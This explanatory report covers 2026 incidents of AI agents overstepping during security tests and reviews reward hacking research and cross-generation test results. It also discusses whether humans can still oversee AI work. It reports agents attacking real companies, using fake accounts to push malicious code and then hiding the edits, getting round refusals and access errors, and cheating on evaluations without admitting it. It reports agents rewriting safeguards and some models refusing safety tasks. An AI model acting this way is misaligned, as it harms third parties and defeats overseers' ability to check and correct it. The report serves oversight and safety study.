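The outside investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the period and questions it covered and could remove confidential details, although the investigators said they had noted any important removals. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. According to The Decoder, METR had previously proposed that such inquiries also cover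 which training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions were outside the agreed scope.

### Three companies breached in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during six runs, the earliest in April. It found all three cases within two days of starting to look. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

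In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and had asked it to break into a fictional target. But the model had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor Irregular, so the boundary was missing from the start. The models differed in what they did when they came across evidence that their targets were real.

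The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. A fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real company's web address, and the model attacked the real company in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic's general explanation is that the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's detailed account describes that assumption in only two of the four runs, so the other two look more like overreach.

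Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company. The model took the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded that it was not on the real internet, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. This was a factual error, though one that made it easier for the model to justify finishing its task.

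An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the target was real and stopped on its own.

Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is fair for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7. It also notes that only the newest of the three models stopped, but rightly cautions that three isolated incidents can't establish a trend.

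Anthropic found break-ins of this kind in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of what these models do when they meet a real system, because Anthropic found no such break-in in the other runs to compare with these six. In five runs, a model concluded during an attack that its target was real, and in four of those it continued the attack.

### The UK institute's 19 unsanctioned actions

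On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from a hacking test and shut down the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by an agent running Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people and used their accounts to press one of the people who maintain the project to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases the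 outcome had depended on a person being alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking, so the agents didn't break out of anything. It had also set no boundary telling them to leave real people alone, because it assumed that a model with safety training wouldn't need one. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to the agent within the rules. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake doesn't explain every case.

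Whether this was also overreach depends on if the agent believed its targets were real, and AISI says the evidence so far is mixed. The agent's editing of the posts suggests that it expected the maintainer to object. Of the well-documented cases, this one comes closest to resistance, because the agent deceived a human who was trying to check its work. However, the maintainer wasn't supervising the agent and couldn't have switched it off, and AISI reported no attempt by the agent to interfere with its own shutdown.

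On the day AISI published its report, a second testing organisation disclosed cases of its own. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, across the two organisations' tests, some attempts to break into outside systems had succeeded.

### The disclosures of the autumn

OpenAI published six more incidents in September, when it also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The most striking, from the headline of Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, involved the removal of an "obligation to be subservient". This would clearly count as breaking a boundary if it disabled a control that let people stop the agent. It would be less clear if it only deleted a line from a page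 of notes, although that may still sound like resistance.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). By the start of October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In mid-October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

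ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that came to light after the Hugging Face incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Inc. Russia, his complaint also mentions Australian government sites, along with the Wikimedia Foundation, the software registry RubyGems and a site called DseWiki. The complaint alleges that agents entered a foreign government's databases of health information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). No court has tested these claims.

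Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed a case in which a reset wiped an agent's context and the agent then wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour was an unwanted side effect of safety training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Nothing OpenAI disclosed suggests that the scripts would have helped with a task, so this doesn't look like overreach, and error is the best available label.

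In October, the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). Such an attempt could come from a faulty setting, a model pursuing its task, or someone's deliberate design.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who noticed, and when | Known harm | Kind of breach | Source |
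|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, 8–20 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | Code ran on 41 servers; agents took credentials, some data and four private repositories | Overreach | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four test runs | Anthropic, 24 July | Agents took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Missing boundary, then probably overreach | Anthropic |
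| Claude Mythos 5, software package | Anthropic, 24 July | Malicious code ran on 15 systems; the agent took a security company's credentials | Missing boundary and error | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's research model | Anthropic, 24 July | The agent broke into one company's application | Missing boundary; the agent stopped on its own | Anthropic |
| UK institute's tests, 25–28 July | AISI's security staff, 28 July | None found | Missing boundary, possibly overreach | AISI |
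| "Obligation to be subservient" | OpenAI, made public in September | Not established | Possibly resistance | Forlini |
| US government websites | OpenAI, made public on 25 September | Not established | Unclear | Global News |
| Australian government website | OpenAI; date unclear | Unauthorised access | Unclear, possibly overreach | ITPro |
| Email scripts, autumn | OpenAI, made public on 18 November | None; the agent never ran them | Probably error | Hindustan Times |
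| Qwen3.8 upload attempt | Cohere, made public in October | None reported | Unclear | The Vanguard USA |

None of these cases involves misuse, but that doesn't show that misuse is rare. The cases come mostly from companies and testers checking their own agents, while a criminal who used an AI model to break into a bank would appear in police files.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Axios called the six incidents in September "safety incidents", while Fortune described them as "agents going rogue". After the UK tests, Scientific American held the agents responsible in its headline, *AI agents went rogue again*, while Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

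People who dislike the word "rogue" point to badly built tests. McKerchar (2026), writing for the security firm Sophos, called the Hugging Face break-in more a containment story than an attacker story and argued that long-established security practice still determines how such cases turn out. OpenAI's later experiments support part of this view. When OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software it uses in its coding product, their tendency to break into forbidden systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

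That very large improvement suggests that the July agents had no fixed urge to break out, but it doesn't eliminate the problem at scale. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. Those seven might well have failed, because the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing discoveries, but a more capable model might need less help.

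A second objection is that "rogue" attributes human motives to software. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face engineer told the magazine that the agent hadn't been trying to break things and had behaved fairly cautiously. The August investigation found that many agents had explicitly described the attack as out of scope, which contradicted the claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking. But the investigation did support the idea that the agents were trying to complete a task.

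Some of the agents' messages sound human. One agent greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!" Others wrote about altruism and sacrifice as they gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. A model trained on human writing will produce such phrases whether or not it feels anything. But the messages did help to predict behaviour, since agents that wrote about helping the group often went on to do so to the detriment of their own task. The investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which selected many of these anecdotes for them, may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

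On the other side, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, argued in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, using communication and concealment because they helped. This explanation is good but not very comforting, because it fits Hinton's argument that an agent with almost any goal will find more control useful. Cotra's suggestion that this might be the last warning shot is harder to defend, because at least two smaller incidents have followed: an agent's escape from a training session on 20 September and the email scripts.

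A boundary can fail whatever the agent intended, and even if it has no motives at all. Hugging Face's servers still ran the agents' code, and its staff had to repair the servers. AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

Calling these events malfunctions would also mislead people, because a mechanical fault such as brake failure doesn't involve persistent attempts to reach a goal. The July agents kept trying new routes when one was blocked, divided up the work and learned from failed attempts. Engineers who plan only for random faults will underestimate a system like that. The word "overreach" conveys the persistence without suggesting a rebellion.

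Calling an agent "rogue" can also shift blame from the company to its product, though a developer can be negligent even when its agents knowingly overreach. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Both could be right, since a company can be at fault for an industry-wide problem if it saw its agents misbehave in May and June and let the tests continue.

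### What the counts cannot show

California's complaint alleges at least 80 incidents at OpenAI, of which the company had made only 27 public. There were almost no such reports a year earlier, but the difference is not enough to show that AI agents are rapidly getting out of hand.

One problem is that people count different things. The attack on Hugging Face can be counted as one incident, 700 agents, or the 17,600 actions the complaint attributes to them. AISI counted 19 actions that came mostly from a single effort, while Anthropic counted four runs against the same company as one incident.

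Disclosure also changed during the year. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April but surfaced in July, when OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records. A graph of breaches by announcement date would show a sudden rise in the summer, even though some happened in spring. If a company reads 1% of its logs one year and finds one breach, then reads all of them the next year and finds 100, its agents may not have changed.

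Companies were also running more agents for longer. In the ExploitGym tests, the more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to join the message board. So a company can get more incidents from the same model by giving it more time. The published counts are probably too low, though, because two of the organisations Claude broke into had noticed nothing.

The rates depend heavily on test conditions. In AISI's tests, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included an unsanctioned action. In Anthropic's review, which covered several models, about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. The first rate is nearly 5,000 times the second, but the two aren't a fair comparison of how dangerous the agents were. AISI gave its agents open internet access and a very hard task, counted attempts as well as successes, and let later agents find instructions that earlier ones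 had left behind. Anthropic's review covered a large and varied set of tests and counted only successful break-ins. To find out whether agents are becoming more or less likely to overreach, testers would have to give successive models the same tasks with the same safeguards, and also publish the runs without overreach.

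## Whether more capable models keep to their boundaries better or worse

In 2026 a few testers gave successive models the same tasks, and their results conflict. OpenAI's September flagship model broke far fewer rules than its predecessor in nearly every test the company published, but it did much worse in a simulated attack test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). There is good evidence that newer models could do more damage when they overstep, so a model that obeys better isn't necessarily safer.

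All of this concerns behaviour trained into the model. To measure it, testers usually switch off filters and other outside protections, and they often pick unusually tempting situations. Their percentages are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often a customer would see the same behaviour.

### How reward hacking happens

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give helpful answers. People can't judge millions of answers, so the developer asks them to compare thousands of pairs, then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The developer then uses the reward model's score as the measure of helpfulness. In the comparisons, people often chose the longer answer because it was more thorough, so the reward model gives long answers high scores.

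Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. At first the chatbot becomes more thorough and its answers improve. Once they are thorough enough, padding is the easiest way to gain more points, so the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Automatic tests have the same weakness. A test that checks only whether a program prints the right number also rewards a program that prints it without calculating anything.

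*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can push a reward model's score before the real goal suffers. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then used the smaller models to improve a language model's answers. They treated the large model's score as the true one.

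In the simplest version, the language model writes n answers and a small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The true score then followed this formula:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the starting model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's flaws then lower it.

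If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score is 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero by d = 10, where the chosen answers are no better than the starting model's. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

These values are illustrative. Picking the best of 60,000 answers, the most the researchers tried, gives a d of about 3.2, and reaching a d of 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point. The researchers fitted a similar formula for that method, with the logarithm of d replacing the d inside the brackets.

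Larger reward models and more human comparisons both reduced the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculated in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the gain in true quality grows roughly with d or with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Optimising further than the comparisons support therefore brings no gain and may do harm. By this rule, a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the best possible gain. The rule closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. If it holds more widely, developers can't get rid of reward hacking just by collecting more feedback.

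### Two findings from 2022 about stronger models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested whether stronger models exploit a flawed score more, comparing language models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights. The larger model wrote better answers to begin with, but it did not exploit the flawed score more. Its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model as the smaller one's did, and the gap between its flawed and true scores was almost the same size.

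In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that more capable agents often did worse at what they were meant to do. They trained agents to maximize nine deliberately flawed scores across four simulated settings (road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game). For five of the nine scores, performance on the intended goal got worse as the agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, it dropped suddenly once the agents passed a certain size, so results from smaller agents gave little warning.

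In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to join a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small agents merged, slowing the other cars a little, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, where it couldn't slow the others down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

Greater ability sometimes did no harm. In a video game, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping its plane in the air while shooting as little as possible, but measured its success by the game's ordinary points. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start, letting them survive without shooting.

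Differences in setup help explain the two studies' seemingly conflicting results. Gao and colleagues compared models at the same distance from their starting point, and their models could only write answers. Pan and colleagues tested agents that could act, and the larger ones found tactics that the smaller ones had missed. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and that their formula might fail once models could. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

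These experiments are old, and neither used anything like a current agent. But Pan and colleagues' work is the better guide to the present danger, because today's agents also act in an environment where they can find unexpected tactics. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that reward hacking has typically been harmless, as it was in these simulations. But harmless results in toy examples are little evidence of what happens when a similar tactic involves a real company's servers.

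### Why a more capable model might obey better

The traffic agent received only positions and speeds and was trained to increase one number, so it learned nothing about what journeys are for. A language model with the same job would have been trained on a lot of text about commuting, and could infer that nobody who asks for faster traffic wants a car stuck on the slip road. Most limits in ordinary work are unwritten, so a model can keep to them only if it can infer what people mean.

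Many current failures look like poor judgement of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish a task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. OpenAI released the model as its flagship in September, and claimed in the launch announcement that it was substantially better at understanding what users intend. If that is right, some oversteps should disappear as models get better at recognising limits that nobody has stated.

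Greater capability can also make the scoring more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models, which score another model's outputs, left fewer flaws to exploit. Developers already use AI models to grade other models, so better graders could make reward hacking harder even as the models they grade get better at finding flaws.

A model can understand a limit and still break it, though. AISI looked at a group of Astra's test runs that were especially likely to go wrong. In every run, Astra considered what the task allowed in its written reasoning, yet it often attacked forbidden targets anyway. Better understanding should prevent oversteps that come from confusion, but it does much less to prevent those that training has accidentally rewarded. A model that understands scorers better may also be better at tricking them.

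### Two generations of OpenAI models on the same tests

The most detailed comparison between model generations comes from OpenAI, which gave the same tests to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. The table also includes results from two outside testers, AISI and Apollo Research.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
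|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on an off-limits server during very hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Attempts to get round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% | OpenAI |
| Attempts to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Obedience to improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% | OpenAI |
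| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% | OpenAI |
| Severe flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | OpenAI |
| Runs with falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% | Apollo Research, in OpenAI's system card |
| Completed attacks through other people's software | 6.3% | 29.2% | AISI, in Help Net Security |

The first test imitates the situation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took the hardest exercises from ExploitGym and planted a second copy of the answer on a nearby server that the model had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on such servers more than half the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises without cheating. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, although its training penalises cheating elsewhere.

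A model could score zero and still occasionally break a rule. If it did so once in 100 runs on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no breach in 300 runs. OpenAI also cautions that the test covers only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

OpenAI built the test with warnings after Astra had finished training, so the results are harder to attribute to rehearsal. During office work, the model meets an obstacle such as an "access denied" error, and should stop or ask. Astra looked for a way round the obstacle in about one run in five, compared with nearly two in three for Sol. Most of these cases were low-stakes, but one in five is still too often for an agent with access to a bank portal.

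In the simulated office work, written rules told the model when to ask for approval, for example before a purchase. The rules cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8%, while Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3%. OpenAI supplies these rules to users by default, so the gap between the models with the rules is closer to what a customer would notice than the gap without them.

The most realistic comparison used 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The company replayed each conversation up to its last step and let each model finish it, with another AI system simulating the tools. A monitor flagged misbehaviour, and rated it severe if a reasonable user would not expect the action and would strongly object to it. Severe flags fell from 73 to 34, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance.

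Some of Astra's 34 cases resemble the example of the wholesaler's accounts office. When a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, it took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program. In another case, a safeguard allowed only the main version of some software to go live, and Astra rewrote the safeguard to also allow the version it was working on. Astra was flagged for searching for passwords and keys more often than Sol was. This exception matters because a stolen key can open systems far from the original task.

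Astra improved most on tests that resembled the summer's known failures and less in everyday coding. OpenAI may have mainly fixed the behaviour that had embarrassed it, but that can't fully explain the improvement, because Astra also did much better on tests the company built after training.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that training matters more than capability alone. The company ran the office test on three models of the previous generation, Luna, Terra and Sol. On its main health test for professionals, Luna scored lowest and Sol highest. Their rates of harmful outcomes on the office test neither rose nor fell steadily in that order, with Luna at 19.7%, Terra at 13.5% and Sol at 18.8%. Three models are too few to settle the question.

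In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Apollo didn't treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo also had only three days to test Astra.

Protection against misuse shows a broadly similar trend. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, described safeguards as improving, though testers could still bypass them in every system they tried.

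### The UK institute's simulated attacks

AISI tested Astra before its release to see whether it would attempt a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others will install. The test used a situation that OpenAI's tests did not cover. AISI gave the model a difficult hacking exercise, told it that earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as if internet access was on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

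Astra sometimes carried out such an attack from start to finish. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how the model found a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it and invented several identities. Astra built trust with harmless contributions, then posted supportive comments from its other accounts until the simulated reviewer accepted the code. An agent running Claude Mythos 5 had tried something very similar on a real project in July, but the maintainer refused.

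Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI had launched Astra as the world's "most aligned" model. Transformer wrote that Astra had quickly done exactly what everyone had spent the previous month worrying about.

The rise across three generations may exaggerate the change in obedience, because completing a supply-chain attack also takes skill. GPT-5.5 might have scored zero because it stayed within its task, or because it tried and failed. But AISI also says that Astra carried out unsanctioned activities at a higher rate, so skill probably isn't the only difference. AISI's main reservation is that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated and may have acted differently as a result.

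Clear instructions greatly reduced the attacks. In an earlier set of AISI's results, which OpenAI published with the launch, the model attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when a sentence explicitly ruled it out. Offices that deploy agents therefore have good reason to state limits explicitly, but they can't count on writing down every limit in advance, or on the model always following the ones they do.

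Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of the runs in those earlier results, which neither older model ever did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking is an improvement if a person answers, but otherwise it can become a formality that the agent completes before carrying out the attack.

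Recent models look better in other tests by the institute. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. Two Claude models often refused safety-related tasks, which is also a failure to follow instructions but is much easier to notice than sabotage. AISI later found no sabotage and very few refusals by Astra.

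Cheating was much more common than sabotage. In July, AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking skill, counting as cheating any attempt to reach the goal by a forbidden or out-of-scope action. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Sol tried this in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When the testers asked afterwards, the models often didn't admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The two models come from different companies, so the figures show that cheating was widespread, but not that it was growing.

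Most of these tests also look at one agent at a time. Anthropic compared single AI agents with "AI organisations", teams of agents with a common goal. The teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned with what people wanted. A developer could therefore improve each model and still get worse behaviour when it runs them in groups, as OpenAI started doing in July.

OpenAI later suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico attributes this to concern that safeguards like those AISI switched off for its test may not be enough for future models.

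### Using AI systems to repair AI behaviour

Developers could improve obedience faster if AI systems did some of the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts from the concern that models now help build their successors, so work on their behaviour has to speed up too.

In an early experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents to study how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This problem will matter more if AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again, and they outperformed human researchers.

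In August, Anthropic published a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safety rules. Claude proposed training methods and data, tried them on smaller models, checked the results on public safety tests and revised its approach. It improved the models on all ten failures without making them noticeably less capable.

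For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the starting model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with Claude's method and 68 with the human researchers' method. According to Anthropic, the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had practised on.

That is encouraging evidence against the second premise, because it suggests better AI can produce better-behaved AI. But Claude was raising a score that stands in for good behaviour, which is how reward hacking occurs. The researchers guarded against this by checking the best methods on tests Claude had not seen and with a tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. The methods passed both checks, so Claude had not simply taught the models to pass particular tests.

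A harder problem is that people already knew how to measure all ten failures. AISI built its supply-chain test only after agents had attempted such attacks in the real world, and it calls finding new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question". An automated researcher can repair a known fault very quickly, but it can't start on a new one until someone notices it.

The methods also have to still work on a new generation of models. Testing them on a model 4.7 times larger is a useful check, but a new flagship can differ in its training tasks, its tools and the length of its jobs, as well as in size.

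### How often models overstep, and how much harm one overstep can do

Most of these tests count how often a model oversteps. The risk also depends on how much damage each overstep does, and the two can move in opposite directions:

expected harm per job = chance of an overstep × average harm of an overstep

Suppose the furniture wholesaler's old agent oversteps in one job out of 1,000, and each overstep costs €200 to fix. The expected harm is 20 cents a job. A new agent oversteps in only one job out of 4,000. In 99 of every 100 oversteps the damage is still €200, but in the other one the agent finds a flaw in the bank portal that the old agent would have missed, and €400,000 leaves the account. The average overstep now costs about €4,200, so the expected harm is about €1.05 a job, roughly five times what it was with the old agent, even though the new one oversteps a quarter as often.

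Ordinary testing would probably miss an expensive overstep that happens once in 400,000 jobs. A test on the scale of OpenAI's 54,218 coding tasks would have only about a 13% chance of including one. The testers would correctly report that the new agent oversteps less, but their report would probably leave out the expensive overstep.

Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained and also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a mountain guide whose greater skill leads clients to attempt more dangerous climbs. Anthropic has also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A one-word change on a company's own scale is weak evidence about the size of the danger, but it is notable that Anthropic raised the rating while reporting better behaviour.

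Independent tests support the idea that the possible damage has grown. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. Models started outside the network and had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The median run by length took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

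The models were following instructions in that test, so it measured their ability, not their obedience. The network had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system was watching for intruders. One standard Windows defence was off, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, said the result didn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team. Even so, an agent with Astra's skills that left its task could get into some networks that would have stopped Sol.

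The evidence on severity is more reassuring for everyday work. Astra's remaining oversteps in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks were not more serious on the whole than Sol's. Sol received one severe flag for about every 145 milder ones, and Astra received one for about every 217. But OpenAI's scale reflects how strongly a user would object to an action, which is only loosely related to how much damage the action does. A user would strongly object to an agent deleting a folder without asking, even if a backup existed.

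How much harm an overstep can do also depends on what people let the agent access. If the new agent at the wholesaler can still only draft payments, and the bank has repaired its portal, the €400,000 loss can't happen that way. The office keeps the full benefit of the lower overstep rate only if it leaves the agent's permissions roughly unchanged. It will probably expand them, because people usually buy a more capable agent to give it more to do.

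## Whether people can still check what AI systems do

People are falling behind in reading AI systems' work and written reasoning, two of the main ways of checking these systems. This supports the fear's third premise, that people's ability to notice and correct AI misbehaviour grows more slowly than AI capability. The best counterargument is that AI systems can do much of the checking. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if people have good reason to trust the AI doing the checking.

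In September, the American news station KEYT reported a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' ability to reliably monitor and control them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace either, although companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents. The attack on Hugging Face supports her argument, since OpenAI needed a week afterward to trace it to its own agents.

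### Reviewing the work

The most direct check is to read what the AI system produced. At the furniture wholesaler, the head of accounts looks at each large payment before she releases it. Similarly, a programmer bundles code changes into a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the changes go into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this habit at one mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year. The engineers reached it in the tenth month. By then the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

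The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to read, and the pull requests were longer.

| Pull requests at the company | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person other than the author reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote at least one comment on it | 39% | 21% |
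| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| Median length | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of pull requests that no human colleague reviewed grew faster than their share, because the total also grew. If the share rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew 3.1-fold, the number grew about ninefold.

Figures from He and colleagues suggest that people did not get much faster at careful review, though the researchers did not time anyone reading. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the silent approvers probably skimmed the code, but some may have read it closely and found that an AI tool had already raised their objections.

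The code did not obviously get worse. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI review may have caught what people missed, or much of the earlier human review may never have caught much. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures are also a poor test of whether an agent has overstepped, because developers undo a change when it breaks something. Code that works but gives an agent access it shouldn't have would stay in place until somebody noticed.

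This was one company, with unlimited AI tools and a public target, so most firms will have moved more slowly. AI developers, which use agents heavily, may have moved faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests in which the researchers found no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it.

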